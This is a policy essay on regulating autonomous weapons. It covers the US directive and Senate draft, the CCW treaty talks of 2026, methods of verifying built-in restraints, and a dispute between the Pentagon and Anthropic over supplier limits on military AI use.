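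The claim about target profiles is the most open to challenge. No profile for military vehicles is perfect either, so what matters is how many errors a weapon makes, and recognition software is improving quickly. A ban based on today's error rates might look out of date in ten years. Zając's moratorium is better than a permanent ban in this respect, because states could end it if the evidence changed.

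Some opponents argue that it is wrong for a machine to kill people because their shape and heat match a pattern, however accurate the match. Better sensors cannot resolve this moral objection. But anyone who makes it has to explain why such a death is worse than one caused by an artillery shell, which kills whoever is nearby.

A ban would weaken an army most when jamming has cut off its piloted drones and enemy infantry are attacking, and would have little effect where a person can still see the video and decide. For now, the case for a ban or moratorium seems stronger than the case against, because no army has published evidence that its weapons can recognise surrendering or wounded people in combat. It is fair to expect that evidence before armies use such weapons, since the people whom errors would harm cannot test the weapons themselves.

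### What the American directive asks of designers

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on the design of these weapons, Directive 3000.09. The latest version known to have taken effect dates from January 2023. According to CSIS, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

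The 2023 directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is that designs let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not approve each strike. American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the surroundings (Just Security).

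Some provisions are more concrete:

- **Time and area.** A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.
- **Deactivation.** Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
- **Lost links.** If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen.
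- **Testing and approval.** Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The directive does not set a maximum time or area. Its rule on lost links applies only to semi-autonomous weapons, so the imaginary drone with File B, which is fully autonomous, could keep attacking after jamming cut its link. The directive also does not require a weapon to give warnings, demand surrender or recognise surrender. It leaves these matters to the general duty to follow the law of war.

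Because the directive is policy, the executive branch can rewrite it without Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that foreign adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 June, that would put design requirements for autonomous weapons into law. The weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes that permit manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing error rates. The draft forbids using autonomy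 or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It was far from certain to pass, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Liang lists no requirements for warnings or surrender.

### The expert group's draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which the landmine protocol belongs. Its group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a definition covering systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Read literally, "and/or" could cover a drone whose pilot picks a target and whose software then identifies and strikes it on its own, which the American definition leaves out.

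The group had already agreed in its 2023 report that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The United States and Russia both accepted this wording, so the idea of such limits is less controversial than the dispute over a treaty suggests. But "where necessary" lets each state decide for itself when limits are needed, and the list does not include warnings or surrender demands.

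The later draft binds nobody yet, so any duty to warn people still comes from the general law.

A future agreement could add narrower duties. It could require any weapon that guards a fixed place against people on foot to give a spoken challenge, and forbid it from treating silence as hostility. This would make more sense than requiring a warning from every autonomous weapon, which would be pointless for guns that shoot down missiles. A general duty to demand surrender would be harder to justify, since soldiers have no such duty. States could instead require any weapon that targets people to hold fire on those who clearly surrender. This would only repeat existing law, but it would force designers to provide for surrender.

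### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations was broad before the conference. In September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including a majority of the convention's members. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the resolution referred only to "an instrument", so a vote for it was not a promise to support a binding treaty.

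The convention works by consensus, which gives each of its 128 members a veto. The plans became less ambitious as the conference approached and again during it.

| | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by the seven states | 25 days of negotiations, ending in 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Proposal by the committee chair, Peru's ambassador | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
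| Outcome on 21 November | Expert work in 2027 and 2028 | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran until after four the next morning. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International, and diplomats spent hours arguing over a few words. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

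The experts can now work on the substance, including design limits, before states decide whether the rules will be legally binding. That may help, because states can agree more easily on what a timer should do than on whether to make it a legal requirement. But any of the 128 states can still block a protocol in 2028. States could instead negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The resulting treaty could be stricter and take less time to negotiate, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join it.

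### Why restraint is hard to see

A treaty's success depends partly on whether anyone can detect a breach. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their length, but a drone programmed to spare people with raised hands looks the same as one that isn't, because the difference may be a few lines of code. Even if inspectors examined that code, the owner could replace it soon after they left.

States also have reasons to hide the limits they build into these weapons. An enemy who knows that a drone will not strike within 200 metres of a school can park its tanks beside the school, and one who knows the threshold for an attack can test camouflage against it. But an army that wants people to surrender to its machines has to publish the method, because soldiers can use a sign or a safe road only if they know about it.

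A state's own lawyers can open the weapon, read the code and order more tests, while a rival usually has to rely on what the state chooses to reveal. The lawyers are therefore easier to convince, and the common methods of checking differ in whom they can convince as well as in what they can establish.

| Method | What it can establish | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often one version errs in certain conditions | Install a different version afterwards |
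| Logging | What the weapon registered and which rules it applied | Delete or withhold the records |
| Sealed hardware | That the inspected weapon contains a physical limit | Build other weapons without it |
| Published doctrine | What the state has promised | Ignore or rewrite the doctrine |

### Tests and updates

A test result applies only to the software version tested. At 100 staged surrenders a day, the 3,000 trials in the earlier calculation would take a month. If developers update the recogniser every two weeks, they will replace each version before testers can finish its trials.

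Testers can record the trials once and run each new version of the software on the recordings, which might take hours instead of weeks. This would catch an update that made the software worse at recognising the recorded surrenders, but it would not catch problems with a new camera or show how the drone would move to get a better view. Developers might also tune the software to do well on those recordings, so testers need to keep some of them secret.

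Updates also correct dangerous errors, so armies cannot simply forbid them. It would be better for engineers to put the boundary, timer and strike cap in a sealed component that nobody can change in the field, and let developers keep improving the recogniser. A bad update could then make the drone strike the wrong things, but the drone would still be held to its area, time limit and maximum number of strikes.

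Checking built-in restraint takes money and independent staff. Liang notes that the Senate draft would give the main testing job to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Logs that keep a secret

A drone's log can show an investigator whether the drone registered a raised hand and which rule made it attack anyway. But an attack drone usually destroys its log along with itself, and without a radio link it cannot send a copy first. The army that owns the log may also refuse to hand it over.

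Cryptography could let an army keep its thresholds secret during the fighting while letting investigators detect whether it rewrote them afterwards. A computer can turn a file into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Before a mission, the army could give a neutral body the hash of its settings file, and the hash alone would reveal nothing useful about the settings. After a disputed strike, the army would produce the file, and investigators would check that it gave the same hash.

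This would not prove that the drone had used that file. A dishonest army could also deposit hashes for a strict file and a loose one, then produce whichever file looked better. To prevent that, the neutral body would have to accept only one hash for each drone and mission. Armies would first have to agree to the scheme.

Enemies already inspect wreckage, which is a cruder form of checking. Ukrainian investigators reportedly found a list of target types in the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike. Investigators need nobody's permission to do this, but they can do it only after a strike, and designers can prevent it by encrypting the computer's memory.

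### Physical limits and published promises

A physical limit, such as a small battery, is harder to remove than one written in software. Some nuclear weapons already have physical locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. These locks restrain individual officers but not the state, which holds the codes. A sealed limit on an autonomous weapon would likewise protect well against a careless unit but poorly against a government that had decided to break the rules.

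Inspectors could check a declared stock with a fairly small random sample. If one drone in twenty had an illegal modification, examining 60 would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling fails if the owner keeps the modified drones in another warehouse, which is easy to do with cheap weapons. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS, so a country with similar factories could replace its inspected stock within weeks.

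Published doctrine is the easiest restraint to change, as the order to rewrite the American directive in 90 days shows. Officers can still cite it when they receive an order that contradicts it, and allies can complain about a breach, but a rival will give it much less weight.

### Weapons that can only defend

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related problem on a larger scale. Rivals of the United States may attack first if they fear that it will gain overwhelming power from advanced AI and use it to destroy them. One speculative remedy is the "active shield", proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler in 1987, a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its offensive use. For example, it might fire only once it detects that its owner is under attack.

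Patell and Guest doubt that active shields would easily reassure anyone. Rivals would need to know that the weapons had the constraint, and that the United States could not tamper with it and was not building replacements without it. Active shields would also have to make up enough of the American arsenal, because a rival gains little if half the missiles can still attack first.

Even if a shield is sealed and verified, its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep it locked. This also makes agreement harder, since each side has a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

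A geographic limit is simpler, because the weapon has to establish only its location, not who started the war. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. False position signals could defeat this too, but engineers would have a narrower problem to solve. Even an imperfect limit would be useful if it made a surprise attack on the rival likely to fail, because the rival would then have less reason to strike first.

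A state is much more likely to convince a rival that its autonomous drones cannot cross a border than that they will recognise surrender. But the second restraint does not depend on the rival's trust, because a drone that holds fire on a man with raised hands saves his life even if his government doubted that it would.

### When suppliers set the limits

A company that sells AI to an army can add its own restrictions through its terms of use. In 2026 such restrictions led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that, according to Liang, would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

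In retaliation, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum went further and barred suppliers from cutting off AI that the military uses, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports.

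The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon held that a supplier should accept any use the law allows, while Anthropic held that two uses should stay off limits even if they were lawful. The Pentagon also had a practical concern, because no army wants to depend on software that a company might withdraw during a war. CSIS argues that the government should own the software that directs drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". But if a supplier's limits are removed, the only remaining limits on American forces are the general law and a directive that the Pentagon itself was rewriting.

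Supplier terms restrained one company's products in 2026, but the company suffered heavily for insisting on them, and no public evidence shows that any weapon behaved differently as a result. Such terms also have limited reach, because most attack drones use small recognition programs that an army can develop itself or buy elsewhere. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and install it in a drone, and the model's developer would probably never find out.
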